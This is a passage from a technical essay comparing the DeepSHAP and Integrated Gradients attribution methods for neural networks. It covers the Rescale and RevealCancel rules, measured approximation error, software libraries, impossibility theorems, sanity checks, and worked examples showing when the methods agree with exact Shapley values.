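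DeepSHAP runs the network only on real inputs, but the Shapley value it approximates is defined by the network's outputs for mixtures of inputs, such as one photograph with patches of another. Skipping those strange mixtures makes the approximation less accurate.

### Inputs that cancel

The Rescale rule sees only the total change at each unit, so it can miss an input whose effect another input cancelled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which splits the change in $z$ into the part $\Delta z^+$ from inputs that pushed it up and the part $\Delta z^-$ from inputs that pushed it down. For a unit $g$ with baseline value $z'$, the positive part is credited with

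$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[g(z' + \Delta z^+) - g(z')\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[g(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - g(z' + \Delta z^-)\bigr]$$

and the negative part by the same formula with the signs exchanged. These are the Shapley values of a game with two players, one for everything that pushes up and the other for everything that pushes down.

For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives $x_1$ all the credit, while the Shapley value splits it equally. A network can compute this minimum as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Inside the ReLU, $x_1$ contributes +1 and $x_2$ contributes −3. Adding $x_1$ first raises the ReLU's output by 1, and adding it after $x_2$ leaves the output unchanged, so $\Delta y^+$ is the average, 1/2. By the same reasoning, $\Delta y^-$ is −1/2. Subtracting the ReLU leaves $x_1$ with $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ and $x_2$ with 1/2, which are the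 exact Shapley values. The Rescale rule gives $x_1$ all the credit, as IG does.

Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, then used each method's attributions to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase in order to turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6. RevealCancel moved the network's score towards the target digit more than IG or Rescale did. IG did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to them that saturation was uncommon in this network.

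They also trained a network to detect whether artificial 200-letter DNA sequences contained both of two short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. IG and Rescale occasionally missed one of the patterns. Applying RevealCancel to the final fully connected layer fixed this, but applying it to every layer added noise. Rescale assigns no credit to the inputs of a convolutional unit that never fires, but RevealCancel can, even though the unit may be responding to random letters.

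In these experiments, DeepLIFT does better than IG only when DeepLIFT uses RevealCancel in at least one layer. The usual DeepSHAP software uses Rescale throughout, so its users may not see the same advantage.

### Max-pooling

Many image networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep the largest activation in each small window. The gradient assigns all the credit to that activation, and Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to do better. Lundberg and Lee proposed using Shapley values, which are easy to compute for a maximum. Once the inputs are sorted, the calculation takes time proportional to the square of their number, while the general formula takes exponential time.

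Lundberg and Lee illustrated Shapley values with a story about three men who earn a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The men score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5. Either of the first two could have earned $4 alone, so they split that equally, and the first man gets the last dollar because only he could have earned it. The Shapley values are therefore $3, $2 and $0. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money and 30 others to divide credit for a sickness score between two symptoms. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the alternatives.

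That supports using the Shapley value to define fair shares in simple problems, but it is little evidence for DeepSHAP, which must also propagate those shares through many layers. In an experiment with a digit-recognition network, Lundberg and Lee estimated Shapley values by sampling 50,000 altered inputs and compared the estimates with two versions of DeepLIFT. Chen and colleagues note that Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper introduced DeepSHAP only briefly and informally.

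### How much of the Shapley value survives

Chen and colleagues describe Rescale as a one-partition approximation. A $K$-partition approximation divides a unit's inputs into $K$ blocks, computes exact Shapley values with the blocks as players, and shares each block's value among its members in proportion to their contributions. RevealCancel uses two blocks and Rescale uses one. In a game with one player, the Shapley value assigns the full total to that player, so Rescale involves no averaging over orders.

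In the two-input network, putting both features in one block splits the ReLU's output of 2 in a two-to-one ratio, giving attributions of (4/3, 2/3). RevealCancel gives the same result because both features increase the ReLU's input, so it groups them in one block. Only putting each feature in its own block gives the exact Shapley attributions of (1.5, 0.5). Adding blocks makes the approximation more accurate, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

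DeepSHAP also loses accuracy when it combines attributions across layers. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out that the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. Even if every layer had exact Shapley values, multiplying them together would not give those of the whole network.

Chen and colleagues prove by induction, working backward from the output, that DeepSHAP preserves completeness. At the last layer, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(b)$ because the proof assumes that the rule for each layer is complete. To pass credit back from a unit, the method divides the unit's credit by the unit's change and multiplies the result by each input's contribution to that change. Those contributions sum to the change, so the inputs together receive exactly the unit's credit. The total therefore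 stays the same back to the features. A unit that did not change would cause a division by zero, but it has no credit to pass on, so the method can set the ratio to 0. After averaging over the background, the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output for the background.

Chen and colleagues also prove that DeepSHAP gives exact Shapley values when every layer is linear. This is a weak guarantee, since Ancona and colleagues show that IG and even gradient times input also give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a baseline of zero.

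Lundberg and Lee used consistency to argue for Shapley values over DeepLIFT, but their own approximation, DeepSHAP, does not satisfy it in general. DeepSHAP satisfies local accuracy and missingness without always producing Shapley values, so by their theorem it must violate consistency.

Chen and colleagues concede that DeepSHAP is biased and does not guarantee implementation invariance. They recommend it for debugging models and finding scientific leads, particularly when the network or the input is very large. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with axiomatic guarantees to completion, or using a model that people can interpret directly.

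### Measured error

Few studies have measured how far DeepSHAP falls from exact Shapley values, because the exact values are available only for small inputs. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, did so on three tabular datasets with 8 to 12 features. They also tested FastSHAP, which trains a second network to predict Shapley values. The errors are root mean squares, in the units of the network's output:

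| Dataset | Features | DeepSHAP | FastSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12 | 0.701 | 0.270 |
| Yeast | 8 | 1.311 | 0.467 |
| TV news | 10 | 0.758 | 0.526 |

DeepSHAP's error was between 1.4 and 2.8 times that of FastSHAP. But the network in this test was specially built so that its Shapley values could be read off its units. Each unit is active only if all the features it depends on are present. If two features contribute 2 and 1 to a unit that outputs 3, each has a Shapley value of 1.5, because neither can activate the unit alone. Rescale divides the output in proportion to the contributions, so it gives them 2 and 1. This design therefore makes Rescale unusually inaccurate, and the errors may be smaller in ordinary networks.

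The same study gives an idea of how much error comes from joining layers. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) builds networks from small modules, each with at most about four inputs, and computes every module's Shapley values exactly. Its shallow networks, which have one layer of modules, also have exact Shapley values overall. Its deep networks keep completeness and missingness but not exactness, and Chen, Lou and colleagues measured errors of 0.412, 0.127 and 0.239 for them on the same three datasets. These errors can't be subtracted from DeepSHAP's because they come from different networks, but they show that perfect rules for each component would still leave an error in the whole network's attributions.

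Ancona and colleagues tested more ordinary networks. Their method, DASP, considers random groups of features of a given size and passes the mean and variance of the resulting activations through the network. They compared it with IG, both DeepLIFT rules and several sampling methods. They left out DeepSHAP because, with a single baseline of zero, it is the same as DeepLIFT with Rescale. For a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, they computed exact Shapley values for 100 test samples, which took 262,144 network evaluations per sample. For DNA sequences and handwritten digits, they sampled feature orders until the values converged, which took about 800,000 iterations for each DNA sequence.

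DASP came closer to the Shapley values than any method based on a backward pass. Ancona and colleagues call the backward-pass methods fast but coarse approximations. On the DNA task, the most accurate of these was DeepLIFT with Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. It approximated the Shapley values better than IG did, but again with the help of RevealCancel.

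### The software

The two best-known Python implementations are DeepExplainer, in Lundberg's shap library, and DeepLiftShap, in Captum, a library for PyTorch networks. As of 2025, both applied Rescale to ReLUs and similar units, and neither offered RevealCancel. At max-pooling layers, they credited only the positions that held the maximum in the input or the baseline, instead of computing full Shapley values. The R package *innsight* implements both DeepLIFT rules, which *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains in detail.

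In PyTorch, both libraries attach their rules to specific types of layer. Any other operation, including one written as a plain function call, keeps its ordinary gradient. The attributions then come from a mixture of multipliers and gradients, and may not sum to the change in output. DeepExplainer checks the sum by default and stops with an error if it is too far off, but Captum reports the discrepancy only if the user asks for it.

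Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are a particular problem because they multiply activations by other activations. DeepLIFT's rules cover only weighted sums with fixed weights and nonlinear units with one input. For a product $ab$ in which both factors start at 0, the Shapley value gives each factor half of $ab$, but the gradient at the input gives each factor all of $ab$, so the attributions sum to twice the change. Anyone who runs DeepSHAP on a transformer should therefore check completeness before interpreting the attributions.

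The label "SHAP values" in published work can also mislead, because the shap library contains another tool for neural networks, GradientExplainer. It computes expected gradients, which are IG averaged over a background set, and uses neither DeepLIFT nor the Rescale rule. A study that reports "SHAP values" for a network without naming the tool may therefore have used a form of IG. If the study finds that these values agree closely with IG, it may have compared two versions of the same method.

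### Running cost

For both methods, the cost is mainly the number of backward passes through the network. DeepSHAP needs one per baseline, and IG needs one per step along the line:

| Method | Backward passes per input | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, one baseline | 1 | 1 |
| IG, one baseline, $m$ steps | $m$ | 20 to 300 |
| DeepSHAP, $K$ baselines | $K$ | 100 to 1,000 |
| IG, $K$ baselines, $m$ steps each | $K \times m$ | 2,000 to 300,000 |

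DeepSHAP needs much less computation than IG for the same set of baselines. In practice, this advantage can disappear or reverse, since DeepSHAP with 1,000 baselines takes more passes than IG with one baseline and 300 steps. GradientExplainer also narrows the gap by reducing the computation for IG. It samples random points on the lines between the input and random baselines instead of following every line in full.

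Chen and colleagues found DeepSHAP faster than methods that estimate attributions by running a model on many altered inputs. In one experiment, a convolutional network extracted features from handwritten digits and a set of decision trees used them to recognise zeros. DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the quickest rival. Replacing the 10% of pixels to which it gave the most positive or most negative attributions changed the output about as much as replacing those selected by the best rival, a sampling estimate of the Shapley value. In the preprint's version of the experiment, each rival used 100,000 samples, so the size of the speed advantage partly reflects that setting.

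This experiment could not include IG, because decision trees have no useful gradients. DeepSHAP can pass attributions through them because its backward step needs only a complete attribution for each model in the chain. Chen and colleagues apply this to a simulated lender whose model uses a credit score and a fraud score from other companies' models. The lender computes an attribution for each score and sends it to the company that produced the score. That company then divides the attribution among the original features without revealing its model. All three companies must use the same baselines. A company whose model is a neural network could use IG for its own part, since IG is also complete.

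## The case against relying on either method

Even if DeepSHAP and IG gave identical attributions for every input, both could mislead in the same way. For example, a blood test might read 5, of which 2 is drift in the instrument, while an empty sample reads 2, all of it drift. A network that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the true value of 3. With a baseline of zero, both methods attribute 5 to the blood test and −2 to the empty sample. A doctor looking for signs of disease might conclude that the empty sample is related to the illness.

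*Explainable AI needs formalization* calls a feature like this one, which has no statistical association with the target, a "suppressor", and lists Shapley values, SHAP and IG among the methods that give such features importance. The attributions correctly show that the network uses the empty sample, but they are a poor guide to the disease.

Agreement may also follow from the axioms the two methods share. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, and whose attributions change little when the function changes little. They prove that if a smooth network is nearly linear, every such method gives almost the same result as the gradient times the distance from the baseline. Two of these methods would therefore agree on such a network even if their attributions were useless. The bound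 on the difference loosens as the function curves more and as the number of features grows, so it guarantees little for a strongly curved network with thousands of input pixels.

### The impossibility theorem

People often read attributions as predictions of how small changes to an input would affect the output. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a network is sensitive to the watermark on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing. It cites a study of clinical trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on a treatment's measured benefit.

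The problem occurs even in networks with a single feature, $x$. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. One network outputs $x/2$, and another outputs $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising $x$ slightly from 2 increases the first output and decreases the second.

The second assumption extends this to many features. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever the output is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution it would have received from its own function alone. The linearity axiom discussed earlier concerns weighted sums of any functions. They can then fix the network's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input and change the function outside it to give the attribution any value. This requires a class of networks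 flexible enough to represent such changes, which ReLU networks are, and a baseline or background that extends outside the neighbourhood.

The theorem covers any rule for deciding between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, from the attributions alone. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right over all networks with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For every rule,

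$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on each and reaches this limit. IG and the Shapley value satisfy the two axioms, but the inference from their attributions to the network's behaviour fails. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, which is a different claim.

DeepSHAP does not strictly meet the assumptions. It is complete if the software has a rule for every operation in the network, but it can violate linearity. Consider two networks that compute the same function:

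$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Suppose a third network adds $x_1 + x_2$ to the first network's output and subtracts the second's. Because the first two networks compute the same function, the third computes $x_1 + x_2$. Linearity therefore requires attributions of (3, 1), but Rescale gives (2.5, 1.5).

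The conclusion still applies to DeepSHAP. The counterexamples in the proof are sums of one-feature functions, and one can build each function as a separate branch of the network. Because Rescale is complete, it assigns the whole change in a branch's output to that branch's only feature. DeepSHAP then gives the same attributions as any complete and linear method, so it fails on the same pairs of networks.

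Bilodeau and colleagues give two responses to the objection that a worst case over all networks may have little bearing on trained ones. The first is a calculation for the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable backgrounds, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

The second is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. The researchers moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output changed. SHAP and IG did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the image datasets. The SHAP values came from general-purpose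 estimators that run the network on altered inputs, so the experiment doesn't measure DeepSHAP itself.

### Questions that still have answers

A defender of IG or DeepSHAP can say that the attribution of 1 was correct for both one-feature networks, because the output rose by 1 between the baseline and the input, and an attribution measures only that change. On this view, the theorem counts against a common use of attributions but not against their definition. I mostly agree, but if the main use of these methods is unsound, their defenders need to show what else they are good for.

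Questions about small changes have more direct answers. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the change is small enough, the gradient at the input identifies perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger changes, one can run the network on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the question is whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, $n$ random trials miss a real effect with probability at most $0.6^n$, so five trials detect it at least 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs.

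Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by giving up completeness and the dummy axiom and keeping only linearity. They first define attributions for functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then approximate the network as a sum of such functions. In one version with two features, the attribution to $x_1$ is the average output when $x_1$ keeps its value and $x_2$ ranges over all its possible values. This average is well defined, but the loan applicant can't use it to work out whether to raise or lower a feature either.

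### Randomizing the network

Another criticism is that attributions may not depend on what the network has learned. To test this, researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. If the heatmap stays the same, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned. A workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that heatmaps from randomized networks closely resembled the originals.

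In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended IG, arguing that the analysis had produced this result by taking absolute values and including black pixels. Black pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten-digit image and always receive zero attribution when the baseline is black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation, which exceeds 0.8 even for two random positive vectors if half their entries are set to zero in the same places.

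Without the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It did not fall further because IG multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, a factor that is the same for both networks. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit image also have a correlation of about 0.42. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reports mixed results for Integrated Gradients (IG). In an ImageNet network, the outline of a bird remained visible in IG's heatmap after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new attributions stayed high. The correlation between the signed values dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When networks were trained on shuffled labels, IG's heatmaps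 still showed the digit, though with different signs. IG's signed values therefore pass the test, but a heatmap that omits the signs can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing useful.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeepSHAP. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, but without the factor $x_i - x'_i$. Without that factor, both DeepSHAP's and IG's attributions changed when the network's weights were randomized. With the factor restored, IG's heatmaps kept the structure of the photograph. DeepSHAP's usual attributions contain the same kind of factor, so its unsigned heatmaps probably have the same weakness. On a network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, IG passed the test even with the factor, since word encodings have no outlines that could appear in the heatmap.

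Methods that pass contributions backward face a more serious version of this problem. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a range of them, and all except DeepLIFT produced heatmaps that hardly depended on the later layers. The reason is that many of these methods pass back only positive contributions. Suppose each layer multiplies the credit of two units by the matrix

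$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

As credit passes through three layers, (1, 0) becomes (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13), while (0, 1) becomes (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). The two results are nearly proportional, so a heatmap for "cat" looks like a heatmap for "dog".

If the matrix has −1s in place of its 1s, the starting points become (5, −4) and (−4, 5) after two layers and remain distinct. DeepLIFT allows positive and negative contributions to mix in this way, and when Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, it failed too. They did not test DeepSHAP, but it averages DeepLIFT attributions, and the Rescale rule passes credit back through the network's ordinary signed weights.

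Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, and the scores are a bad way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that noise scores almost perfectly on the usual image similarity measure, because two noise images never resemble each other. They also found that randomizing a layer can leave much of a network's behaviour intact. In networks with skip connections, the logits before and after randomization were clearly correlated, so a faithful heatmap ought to stay partly the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results also depend on the task. A method that had failed the original test passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label.

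### Shifting the input

In 2017 Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues proposed a test that changes how the input is encoded. The test subtracts a constant from every feature and adjusts the first layer's biases to compensate. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every image, so they argued that the attributions should not change.

For the earlier network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, subtracting 1 from each feature turns the input (2, 1) into (1, 0) and the network into $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + 1)$. If the baseline stays at (0, 0), IG's attributions change from (4/3, 2/3) to (1, 0), and IG fails the test. If the baseline also shifts, to (−1, −1), the attributions stay at (4/3, 2/3), and IG passes.

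The failure occurs when the inputs are shifted but the baseline stays at zero, because zero then represents a different image. An all-zero image is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but white if they run from −1 to 0. Defining the baseline as "a black image" instead of "all zeros" avoids the problem. DeepSHAP avoids it automatically when its background consists of training examples, because these go through the same shift as the input. With a fixed baseline of zero, DeepSHAP fails as IG does.

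### Inputs that never occur

The exact Shapley value, which DeepSHAP approximates, depends on the network's output for mixtures of inputs. Explaining a prediction for a 74-year-old man can mean combining his age with the measurements of a young woman. The training data contain nobody like that, so training does not ensure a sensible output for the mixture. Slack and colleagues exploited this in 2020 to build a biased classifier whose bias SHAP does not reveal, because the classifier gives unbiased outputs for inputs that look like mixtures. This would not work in the same way on DeepSHAP, which never runs the network on mixtures. IG has a similar problem because it runs the network on the dimmed photographs along its path, which may also be unlike the training data.

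Returning to Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition of absence would avoid implausible mixtures. Sarpong and Commey note that this definition agrees with the simpler one only if the features are independent. The conditional definition also brings back credit for features that the network ignores. Chen and colleagues suggest a milder remedy, drawing the background from a similar group. For an older man, a background of other older men produces more realistic mixtures than the general population does.

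Even a method that evaluates a network only on realistic inputs can give attributions that depend on how the network behaves on unrealistic ones. If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every real example, a network that computes $x_1$ and another that computes $101x_1 - 100x_2$ give the same output on all real data. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), both methods give attributions of (1, 0) for the first network and (101, −100) for the second. IG's path contains only realistic inputs, but the gradient measures the effect of changing one feature without the other.

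*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this kind of example as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof. If two correlated features have opposite orders of importance in two equally good networks, no single ranking can match both. A ranking must therefore change from network to network, misdescribe at least one of them, or leave the pair unordered.

Retraining a network can change its attributions substantially. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between attributions from networks that differed in their random starting point. The study presents this as a problem for implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input. Even equally accurate networks can disagree on some inputs, so the attributions may have differed because the networks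 did. Either way, a researcher who wants to learn about the heart from one network's attributions cannot assume that retraining would produce similar ones.

### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley values can misrepresent feature importance. A set of features guarantees a classifier's output if fixing their values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other features take. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set that would lose this guarantee if any feature were removed. They construct classifiers in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero one.

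A function of two on-off features is enough to reproduce the complaint:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

For the input (1, 1), only $x_1$ is relevant, because $x_1 = 1$ guarantees an output of 1 and $x_2 = 1$ does not guarantee any particular output. But with all four rows as the background set, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is −0.5.

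The average for $x_1$ is 0 because its contributions relative to different baselines cancel. It contributes 1 relative to (0, 1), −1 relative to (0, 0), and nothing relative to the other two rows. The values correctly divide the difference between the output of 1 and the background average of 1.5, but relevance is about what guarantees the output. A user who looked at each baseline separately would see that $x_1$ matters.

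Huang and Marques-Silva's examples therefore show that a Shapley value of zero is weak evidence that a feature is unimportant, although they don't show an error in Shapley's formula. A more accurate version of DeepSHAP would not fix this, because the problem is in the exact values. Marques-Silva and colleagues have since proposed keeping the formula and changing $v$. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, then $x_1$ receives 1 and $x_2$ receives 0 in the example. However, computing $v(S)$ requires checking every possible value of the remaining features, which is rarely feasible for a large image network.

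## When the two formulas give the same numbers

A fair comparison of DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG) uses the same baseline for both, because attributions from different baselines generally add up to different totals. With one baseline, DeepSHAP is DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, so we compare Rescale with IG. If the two agree for every baseline in a background set, their averages over the set also agree. We also include exact baseline Shapley values in the comparison, since DeepSHAP is meant to approximate them.

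### Linear and additive functions

All three methods give the same attributions for a linear model, $f(x) = c + \sum_i w_i x_i$. The gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so IG attributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ to it. Rescale uses $w_i$ as the multiplier, which gives the same attribution. Switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its input value changes the output by this same amount regardless of which other features have already been switched, so the Shapley value, which averages that change over all orders, is also $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$.

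IG and Rescale are also guaranteed to give the same attributions when every ReLU is in the same state, on or off, at the baseline and at the input. Along IG's path, the values entering the first layer's ReLUs change linearly, so a unit that is in the same state at both ends stays in that state throughout. The first layer's outputs then change linearly too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Because no unit switches, the network is linear along the path and its gradient is constant. IG and Rescale both multiply this gradient by $x_i - x'_i$.

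Exact Shapley values can still differ, because computing them also involves running the network on mixtures of the baseline and the input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + x_1 - x_2)$ is active along the whole straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 2), so IG and Rescale give (2, −2). The unit is inactive at the mixture (0, 2), and the exact Shapley values are (1.5, −1.5).

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) note in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that IG and exact Shapley always agree for additive functions, which are sums of one-feature functions $f_i(x_i)$. Both attribute $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ to feature $i$. Rescale does the same if the network handles each feature in a separate branch, but it may not if the network mixes the features and later undoes the mixing. For example, Rescale gave (2.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 1) for the previous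 section's roundabout network for $x_1 + x_2$.

### One hidden layer

IG and Rescale also agree on any network with one hidden layer and a linear output, however strongly its units bend. Such a network computes

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(z_j), \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. As the input moves along IG's straight line, each $z_j$ also moves in a straight line, from its baseline value $z'_j$ to $z'_j + \Delta z_j$. The average gradient of unit $j$ along the way is therefore

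$$\int_0^1 \sigma'(z'_j + \alpha\,\Delta z_j)\,d\alpha = \frac{\sigma(z_j) - \sigma(z'_j)}{\Delta z_j}$$

The right-hand side is the Rescale multiplier. IG and Rescale both multiply it by the weights $v_j$ and $w_{ji}$, sum over the hidden units and multiply by $x_i - x'_i$, so their attributions are equal. If $\Delta z_j = 0$, the average gradient is the gradient at that point, which DeepLIFT also uses in that case.

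The proof holds for any number of hidden units and allows direct linear connections from the features to the output. It also covers a convolutional hidden layer, because a convolution is a weighted sum.

The two-input network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is the smallest example. At (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), IG and Rescale both give (4/3, 2/3), while exact baseline Shapley gives (1.5, 0.5). Agreement between DeepSHAP and IG on a network is therefore no evidence that either is close to the Shapley value. The example also contradicts Sarpong and Commey's description of DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single fixed baseline.

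The equality can fail if the output being explained is a probability instead of a logit, because the sigmoid or softmax adds a second nonlinear step. It can also fail if the software uses a rule other than Rescale. According to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), version 0.6.6 of the original DeepLIFT package used RevealCancel on fully connected layers by default, so its attributions could differ from IG's even with one hidden layer.

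### Adding a second layer

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale gives the same attributions as IG within any single layer, and calls Rescale "layerwise Integrated Gradients". In effect, Rescale uses a separate straight path at each layer, from that layer's activations on the baseline to its activations on the input. IG uses one straight path from the baseline to the input, and the deeper layers' activations usually follow bent paths as the input moves along it.

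This matters when features affect the output at different points along the path. Take $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + x_2$ and let the output be $h$ capped at 1, a crude stand-in for a sigmoid. A network can compute the cap as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h)$. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (2, 1).

Along IG's path, $x_2$ raises $h$ from the start, but $x_1$ has no effect until halfway. The output reaches its cap two thirds of the way along, when $x_2$ has contributed 2/3 and $x_1$ only 1/3. Rescale instead uses only the values at the two ends of the path. Each feature has added 1 to $h$ by the end, so Rescale attributes 1/2 of the output to each. Exact Shapley also gives (1/2, 1/2), because either feature alone is enough to reach the cap.

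The extra layer works against Rescale in the pair of equivalent networks from the previous section, which Sundararajan and colleagues built:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

The two networks compute the same function. The values inside their outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and both values are then zero or negative, so both networks output 0. Each outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at (3, 1).

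In $f$, the two inner ReLUs are on along the whole path, so the value inside the outer ReLU rises linearly from −1 to 1, and the network behaves as if it had one hidden layer. The outer ReLU is on for the second half of the path, so its average gradient is 1/2, which equals its Rescale multiplier. Both methods therefore give (1.5, −0.5).

In $g$, the inner ReLU for $x_1$ switches on partway:

| Part of the path | Inner ReLU for $x_1$ | Outer ReLU | Gradient for $x_1$ |
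|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | off | off | 0 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | on | off | 0 |
| 1/2 to 1 | on | on | 1 |

The gradient for $x_1$ averages 1/2, so IG attributes $3 \times 1/2 = 1.5$ to it and, by the same reasoning, −0.5 to $x_2$. These attributions necessarily match those for $f$. Rescale gives the inner ReLU a multiplier of 2/3, because its output rises by 2 while its input rises by 3. It gives the outer ReLU a multiplier of 1, because its input and output both rise from 0 to 1. The attributions are $3 \times 2/3 = 2$ for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

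Rescale makes two errors on $g$. First, it uses 1 as the average gradient of the outer ReLU, but the true average is 1/2, because the ReLU's input falls from 0 to −1/3 before rising to 1, so the unit is on for only half the path. Second, it multiplies the average gradients of the two ReLUs, and the product of averages generally differs from the average of the product. Even with the true averages, 2/3 and 1/2, it would get 1/3 for $x_1$, whose gradient averages 1/2.

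The exact Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, since they depend only on the networks' outputs. IG therefore matches the Shapley values on $g$, while DeepSHAP does not. RevealCancel also gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

### Is Rescale implementation invariant?

Rescale is not implementation invariant, since it gives networks $f$ and $g$ different attributions although they compute the same function. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless mark DeepLIFT "yes (Rescale)" for this axiom in one table, and conditional on the rule and the architecture in another. The second entry is closer to the truth, but $f$ and $g$ contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, the kind of layers Rescale was designed for, so restricting Rescale to simple architectures does not guarantee implementation invariance.

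If both networks have one hidden layer and a linear output, Rescale gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients (IG) on each. IG gives the same attributions for both networks, so Rescale does too.

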